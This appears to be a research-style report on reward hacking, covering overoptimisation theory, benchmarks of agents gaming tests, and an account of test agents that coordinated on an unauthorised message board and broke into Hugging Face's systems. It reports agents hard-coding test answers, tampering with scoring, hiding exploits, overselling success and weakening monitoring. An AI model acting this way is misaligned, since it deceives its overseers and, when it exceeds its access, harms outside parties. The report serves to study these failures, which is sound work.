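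The researchers chose the faults deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The sudden shifts are the more useful finding, because a developer who extrapolates from tests on a series of small agents could miss a failure that appears only at the next size up.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated the scores from this "gold" model as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

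They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n it comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R fits these curves:

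best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and b how quickly further optimisation undoes the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve gives:

| Distance d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score R | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The true score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. These coefficients were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, whereas Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. For reinforcement learning, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.4 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

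Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with a higher true score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, but the language models already wrote competent answers before optimisation began, while the traffic agents had to learn to drive, and only the larger networks found the trick of stopping on the ramp. Comparing only two model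 sizes also provides little evidence. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

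Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when simulated noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about as well.

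They also prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

Let σ be the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence the designer allows, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest increasing K in line with log(pM), because a larger K risks overoptimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

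Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula shows how K should grow but not what value to choose. The limit also does not explain why the true score falls. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are less well calibrated. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used no human judgements, so the formula still needs testing in ordinary training.

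### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however hard an agent optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. One proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the owner's reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

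The first proxy is also hackable if the robot can choose its tasks at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of them earns less under the proxy (0.5) but more under the true reward (1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite process where random policies are allowed, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. This remains true when only policies that score close to the best are considered. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others.

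Neural networks usually produce random policies, so under the theorem almost no imperfect proxy can be guaranteed unhackable. This does not mean that training will go wrong, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the pair of policies differs by a tiny amount or training would never find either of them. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that a policy that solves climate change would make a dishwashing robot's reward hackable, but the robot is unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

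*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result but assumes more. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being and uses all its resources throughout, the rewards change like this:

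| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the neglected attributes are plentiful, so losing some does little harm. Later, each small gain in revenue or engagement takes away much more diversity and well-being. In this version no attribute can fall below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can make the person arbitrarily badly off. The proof assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when attributes bring diminishing returns or take increasing resources to improve.

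Real agents stop before optimisation is complete, and aims do not always compete. In a tokamak, for example, progress on one aim mostly helps the others. The theorem applies best to processes such as recommendation, where attention given to one thing is unavailable for another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about choosing among a very large set of outcomes. Aouad and colleagues describe its model as close to their own. The paper discusses limiting optimisation power as one way to reduce the risk.

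### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The usual way to limit optimisation of a language model is to penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

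Lowering β can sharply increase how often the optimised model exploits an error in the proxy. Suppose the reference model gives an exploitative answer 0.1% of the time, and the proxy scores it 5 points higher than every other answer. The optimised model gives that answer about 1% of the time with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. A designer who tested the first two settings might not expect the result of the third. If the reference model already gave the exploitative answer 20% of the time, even β = 2 would raise this to 75%.

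In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more for the true score than stopping training sooner would have. At any given KL divergence, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, though the proxy score was higher with it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are relatively common.

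For example, suppose one answer in a trillion under the reference policy gets a score a million points too high. An agent could give such an answer once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. The KL divergence would be only about 0.02, but the average score would rise by 1,000 points. At least 999 answers in 1,000 would be no better than before. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion error would be about 7 points, and the same change in behaviour would add only 0.007 points to the average.

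Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference model. When errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they expect that some future sources of reward may not.

The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. An answer that turns up once in a trillion attempts may never appear in training. Light tails do not guarantee a good result in practice either. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, probably because a reward model's errors depend on features such as length instead of occurring at random.

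A KL penalty also measures changes in actions, which can be a poor guide to changes in outcomes. Suppose the server-hall agent can switch off the overheating alarms at midnight, and the reference policy does so on one day in 1,000. A new policy does it every day and otherwise acts identically. This adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence for the day, or less than 0.005 for each of the day's 1,440 decisions, but the share of time the hall spends without alarms rises from 0.1% to 100%. Conversely, an agent that switches at random between two identical fans may change thousands of actions with no effect that matters to anyone.

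The detectors that Pan and colleagues built had a similar weakness. They were meant to flag reward hacking without access to the true reward, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On the epidemic task, a detector based on the average difference in actions scored 45%, where guessing scores 50%, and one based on the range of differences scored 88%. On a traffic task, the first scored 75% and the second only 57%.

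Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead penalise changes in the states the agent visits. They assume a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and define reward hacking as occurring when optimising that proxy produces a policy that does worse than the reference on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. The less strict definition is also closer to what a designer would want to prevent, since it ignores harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward about policies that training would never choose.

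Penalising unfamiliar states makes sense because the correlation gives no information about states the reference policy never visits. In the server hall, the sensor was a perfect guide to the hottest server until the fans could run at different speeds. A penalty on unfamiliar states would discourage an agent from slowing the far fans separately.

However, the penalty can only respond to differences that the state description records. If the description omits the temperature at the far racks, the penalty may not distinguish an overheated hall from a normal one. It also would not discourage neglecting those racks if the reference policy already neglects them. A strict penalty can also prevent improvements. The commercial cooling agents saved energy partly by sometimes running the cooling towers harder than usual, which a strong enough penalty might have stopped them from discovering.

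### Stopping early

A designer can also stop training before the true reward starts to fall. DeepSeek did roughly this when it used its learned reward models only in the last 400 steps of training. But the designer usually can't see the true reward, so she needs some other way to decide when to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. In a finite process, the possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction across it. The policies with the highest return lie farthest in that direction.

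For example, a walker in a fenced field has the proxy objective of going as far north as possible, but the true goal lies 40 degrees east of north. At first, each metre walked north brings 0.77 metres of progress towards the goal. The walker then reaches a fence running 60 degrees west of north. Each metre walked along the fence still gains half a metre north, but it loses 0.17 metres of true progress because the direction of travel is now 100 degrees away from the direction of the goal.

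Suppose the designer knows only that the true direction lies within 40 degrees of north. She can safely let the walker continue while the path is less than 50 degrees from north, because the angle between the path and the true direction stays below 90 degrees. Here she would stop the walker at the fence. If the true direction had instead been west of north, following the fence would have helped, and stopping would have given up that progress.

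Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small processes, rewards and training settings, including grid worlds, trees and randomly generated processes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of process.

The rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and designers rarely know one. The exact calculation also becomes impractical in large processes. Designers are therefore more likely to have people check the agent's behaviour at intervals. That works if the true reward falls gradually, but if it falls suddenly between two checks, the agent will already be behaving badly by the second. The designers then need a saved earlier version to return to and a way to undo what the agent has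 done.

### Changing the reward as the agent improves

Collecting new judgements on the agent's current behaviour corrects the proxy in the places that optimisation has reached. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients of the reinforcement-learning curve stay the same and the distances add up, the true score becomes

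R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, one round gives about 1.0 and four rounds give 4.4. These figures are projected from the curve, not measured in an experiment, and the projection can't hold for unlimited rounds. New judgements also don't fix the part of the error that a captures, such as selection for random errors, or any error the judges cannot see.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing which attributes the reward includes. At each point, the person chooses the attributes that bring the most extra value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, each attribute starts with this ratio:

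- revenue and engagement: 1 / (2 × 2.0) = 0.25
- diversity and well-being: 1 / (2 × 6.8) = 0.07

Rewarding revenue and engagement is therefore a good choice at first. When all four attributes reach 5, every ratio is 0.1, and the person should stop the system. With a fixed reward, the system would keep optimising past this point.

The agent could also hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome in their model. But the agent can't easily hold these attributes constant, because nobody has told it to measure them.

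Regularly updating the reward works only under certain conditions. If the agent can destroy much of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the agent gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources for a rewarded one. They also assume that people can see all the attributes, and that the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to update its reward before the old one starts to do harm.

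## Longer tasks and less supervision

People can only correct a reward if they look at what the agent is doing. If the server-hall operator reads the logs every morning, they can catch and correct bad behavior within a day. Developers now give language-model agents tasks that run for hours with nobody watching, and these agents can take many more kinds of action than an agent that only sets fan speeds.

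### What autonomy consists of

An agent's autonomy is how long it acts between human checks and how much it can affect in that time. Several factors contribute to autonomy, and each worsens the effects of a faulty reward differently.

Less supervision most obviously increases the number of steps an agent takes between checks. The server-hall agent takes 1,440 steps before anyone can correct it if someone checks it every morning, and about 130,000 if someone checks it every three months.

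An agent also has more autonomy if it can change more things. An agent that only sets fan speeds can overheat a rack. If it can also schedule repairs and move work between servers, it has many more ways to raise its score, and the operator will have considered a smaller share of them.

Access to whatever computes the score is a separate danger. If the agent can recalibrate the temperature sensor, doing so may be the easiest way to keep the reading at 24. Programming agents often have this kind of access. Thaman (2026) notes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, puts the test files where the agent can read them.

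Finally, an agent may produce more work than anyone can review. The operator can skim a day's fan settings, but not 50,000 lines of new control software. She has to rely on automatic tests, and nobody checks what the tests miss.

Task length, the amount of supervision, and the range of actions available to a system can vary separately. A chess program may play thousands of games unattended but can only move pieces, while a programming agent that makes a single edit may be able to rewrite the test that scores it. Most experiments change several of these factors at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from length alone.

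### Risk over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of meeting a loophole at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of meeting at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 100 steps the chance is only about 10%, so even a rare scoring fault becomes likely if the task is long enough.

Real steps are not independent, partly because some tasks have loopholes and others don't. Suppose one task in ten has a loophole, which the agent has a 1% chance of meeting at each step. The average chance at the first step across all tasks is still 0.1%, but the agent will meet a loophole in only about 10% of 1,000-step runs, and making the runs longer would barely increase that share.

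Dependence can also make long runs much riskier. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many of the observed hacks came after a model had tried and failed to do the task normally. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance per step of using an exploit during its first 500 steps, and a 1% chance per step after that because it has run out of honest approaches. About 5% of 500-step runs will contain an exploit, compared with over 99% of 1,000-step runs. A developer who extrapolated from the shorter runs would expect about 10% of the longer ones to contain an exploit. Testing shorter runs would not reveal the change, just as testing smaller networks would not reveal the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found with larger ones.

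Meeting a loophole is also different from using it. Some models nearly always leave loopholes alone, so any estimate has to come from experiments.

### Tests of parts and tests of the whole

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing the tests overstates the quality of a large program. It gave programming agents 30 tasks, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that the agent can run while it works, and hidden tests that it never sees.

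The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, they check separately whether the program can select rows, join tables and group results. A hidden test might ask for all of these in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, and for every task the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets of tests. Their measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

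In about 2,000 runs, with several models and ways of organising the work, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the shortest program to the longest. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

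The trend is loose, with program length explaining only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). Zhao and colleagues note that some small programs have difficult interactions between features, while some large ones divide neatly into parts.

Length probably matters because the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. The visible tests averaged 53 per task for programs under 10,000 lines and 54 for those over 25,000, although the long programs were about nine times as long. The longer tasks therefore had much thinner testing, and the experiment can't show how much of the trend comes from length itself. In ordinary software projects, longer programs may well have thinner testing too.

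Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help. As they kept revising their programs, the typical gap never disappeared and the worst gaps often widened.

### Gaming or ordinary failure?

In the most blatant case in SpecBench, an agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. The agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure replaced it with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

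Such deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers classified. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not recognise columns from a joined table.

A gap can also appear when the programmer isn't gaming the tests. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that combines five of them will pass about 77% of the time, which is 18 points lower.

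Zhao and colleagues say that a positive gap reflects gaming, but they also say that the disconnected features are not deliberate reward hacking. If an agent neglects combinations because nothing rewards them, adding combinations to the visible tests should reduce the gap. When they tried this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. The missing reward seems to explain much of the database gap, but on many other tasks the agents probably could not do the work.

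All of these cases count as reward hacking, which is defined by the result, not the agent's intent. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges cheating on evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model understood that it was cheating. That works for deciding whether to trust a test report, but someone trying to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because blocking lookup tables won't help an agent that cannot design a database. SpecBench is better evidence of how far test results can mislead than of how often agents cheat.

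### Chained tasks

Thaman's benchmark checks for exploits directly by recording every command the agent runs and every file it reads or changes. He gave 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly but also had shortcuts. In one task, finding certain records in a large log takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a leftover file containing the answers and copied them, using two tool calls.

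Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also linked up to seven tasks in a chain, where each task needs the previous task's output. Exploits were uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

A constant risk per step would not produce that jump. In the first four tasks of each chain, the agent can check its own results, for example by counting records. In the fifth, the grader for the first time scores something the agent cannot see, such as performance on new data. Thaman concludes that agents take more shortcuts when they can no longer tell whether honest work has succeeded. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the pattern for any one model is uncertain, but the jump appeared in all four families of tasks.

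He then made the honest route harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The median successful honest run took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's increase is too small to be significant on its own, but the overall pattern shows that a clean record on easy tasks is limited evidence of how a model will behave on hard ones.

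Thaman restricted the agents' access to the scoring by protecting the files it used and removing leftover information, and also checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. The tasks were the same, so much of the risk came from the set-up rather than the length of the tasks.

### Exploits that earned nothing

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language or building a working copy of a chat service. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 tasks, with time limits of two to ten hours. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

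The researchers used a language model to help audit every run for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs the agent at least began what looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned any reward.

The researchers had tried to prevent cheating. Before accepting a task, they had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they revised the task if it found any. They also kept the final tests hidden, cut off internet access for some tasks and combined several kinds of check.

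However, the audit only catches exploits that leave traces in the record or set off an alarm. An agent that cheated without doing either would appear to have solved the task. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, and the zero applies only to exploits they identified. Still, it is encouraging that careful scoring stopped so many attempts on such long tasks.

GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. All three faced the same tasks, so task length alone does not make an agent cheat.

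Most of the 526 failed runs that the researchers could classify had ordinary causes: 42% ended with code that did not work and 31% ran out of time. Reward hacking occurred in 15%. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

### Letting a model do the checking

When people can't review everything, they can let the agent or a second model judge the work instead. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tried this on an open-ended task where simulated users, hidden from the agent, determined the real result. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of work, but in 56% of them the result had stayed the same or got worse.

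A second model that read the full text, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts was not much better. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse. It did not accept false progress on a different task, where anyone could verify success from the work itself.

The study is a small pilot by two independent researchers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the explanation is plausible. A judge that reads only the agent's output can't detect what the output leaves out, however carefully it reads, just as the server-hall operator can't learn the temperature at the far racks by reading the one sensor more carefully.

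### Do more capable models cheat more?

SpecBench suggests that more capable models cheat less. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller gaps, although even the strongest models had some.

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, provides contrary evidence. Thaman describes it as a set of programming tasks with tests that a model can pass only by using an exploit. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

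*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on programming problems taken from real projects. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Whether that is cheating depends on the purpose of the task. Looking up a published fix is sensible in ordinary programming work, but it invalidates a test of whether the model can work out a fix itself.

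Rogero reports that cheating generally increased with capability in both studies, except among Claude models in ImpossibleBench and GPT models in Cursor's audit.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies give capability different work to do. An agent has to fail honestly, look for an exploit and find one. With invented numbers, and the same willingness to look in every model:

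| Model | Fails honestly | Looks for an exploit after failing | Finds one | Exploits on ordinary tasks | Exploits on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 10% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Middling | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.4% | 12% |
| Strong | 2% | 20% | 90% | 0.4% | 18% |

On tasks that can be solved honestly, such as those in SpecBench, cheating first rises with capability and then falls as honest work starts to succeed. On impossible tasks, such as those in ImpossibleBench, cheating only rises, because a stronger model finds more exploits and has no honest alternative.

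Models also differ in their tendency to exploit, which seems to matter more than capability. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same underlying model and solved 77.8% and 81.2% of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples.

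All of these figures measure how often exploits occur, not how much skill they require. In 2025, the research group METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks. In one case, the model copied the answer from the reference program and later tampered with the timer that determined its score. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many recent exploits were beyond the ability of any model from before 2024, but leaves open whether exploits will become more frequent as models become more capable.

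An exploit's severity, or how much damage it does, is separate from its sophistication and frequency. The lookup-table compiler took some ingenuity but harmed nobody outside the experiment. A model that cheats once in 1,000 tasks by breaking into another company's computers is more dangerous than one that writes a useless compiler every day. There is strong evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated, but the evidence on frequency is mixed. Severity depends so much on what the agent can access that we can learn little about it from rates on sealed benchmarks.

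### When cheating decides the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, the time horizon is not how long the model can run.

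Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. How the evaluator counts cheating determines whether the task falls inside or outside the model's horizon.

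In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimates were:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

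METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

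METR was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly enough for people to notice. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less, since it might only have become better at avoiding detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, with help from Redwood Research, another safety group.

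The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a security flaw in a given program to obtain a secret string, or flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and the most active ones used very large amounts of reasoning.

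OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 of them used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours of the board's first message, they had a general way to get flags without solving the tasks.

Agents that share what they find lose whatever independence they had. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a shortcut on its own, only about one will find it on average. But there is about a 70% chance that at least one will, and a message board lets all the others use it too.

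Most agents therefore already had the answer that OpenAI's scorer required. Some had read in the public description of ExploitGym that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days because of a mistaken belief about their score, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

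People had chances to intervene earlier. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later responded to related problems did not understand the significance of these findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue.

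The agents' motives remain in dispute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's August report still names looking up solutions as a primary driver, alongside persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. But the outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources for the group.

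Both accounts involve cheating for a score, but they suggest different precautions. Hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that wants to study the scorer. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might help the group, which is harder to explain as an attempt to pass a test. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another post on LessWrong, criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly ordinary.

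Nobody can settle this from the agents' written reasoning alone, because it may leave out what drove them. In Thaman's benchmark, 28% of exploits had no stated justification. The outside investigation also covered little beyond July 7 to 13, and its remit did not include checking OpenAI's own account. The available evidence suggests that most of the agents that joined were trying to secure a score, while a smaller number adopted aims that grew out of the collaboration.

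### Ordinary coding sessions

The task in ExploitGym is to break into software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday work. The research group Transluce has examined transcripts of real programming sessions. Rogero reports that the group looked for agents that lied about succeeding, which it calls overselling, and agents that weakened monitoring or review. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a case it considered flagrant or highly consequential.

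At that rate, a team running 50 sessions a week would have about one severe case a week. These sessions had no hidden test to catch a false claim of success. The developer usually has the agent's report, some tests the agent may have written, and more new code than she has time to read.

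## What an agent learns from an exploit that was rewarded

When a programming agent passes its tests during training by editing them, the pass counts as a success and the agent becomes more likely to do it again. It may also start to cheat on tasks it never trained on, or misbehave in ways unrelated to tests. There is good evidence that rewarded exploits become more common and that some cheating carries over to new tasks. The evidence for wider misbehaviour is much less consistent.

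### From a lucky pass to a habit

Suppose a model looks up the published fix in 1% of its attempts at programming tasks and works honestly in the rest. Looking up the fix passes the tests 95% of the time, compared with 40% for honest work. The developers keep the attempts that passed and train the next version to imitate them.

Each round multiplies the odds of looking up the fix by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. After five rounds the model looks it up in 43% of its attempts, and after eight rounds in 91%. If honest work passes only 10% of the time, the model reaches 90% in three rounds. The group-relative update differs in detail but pushes the model in the same direction.

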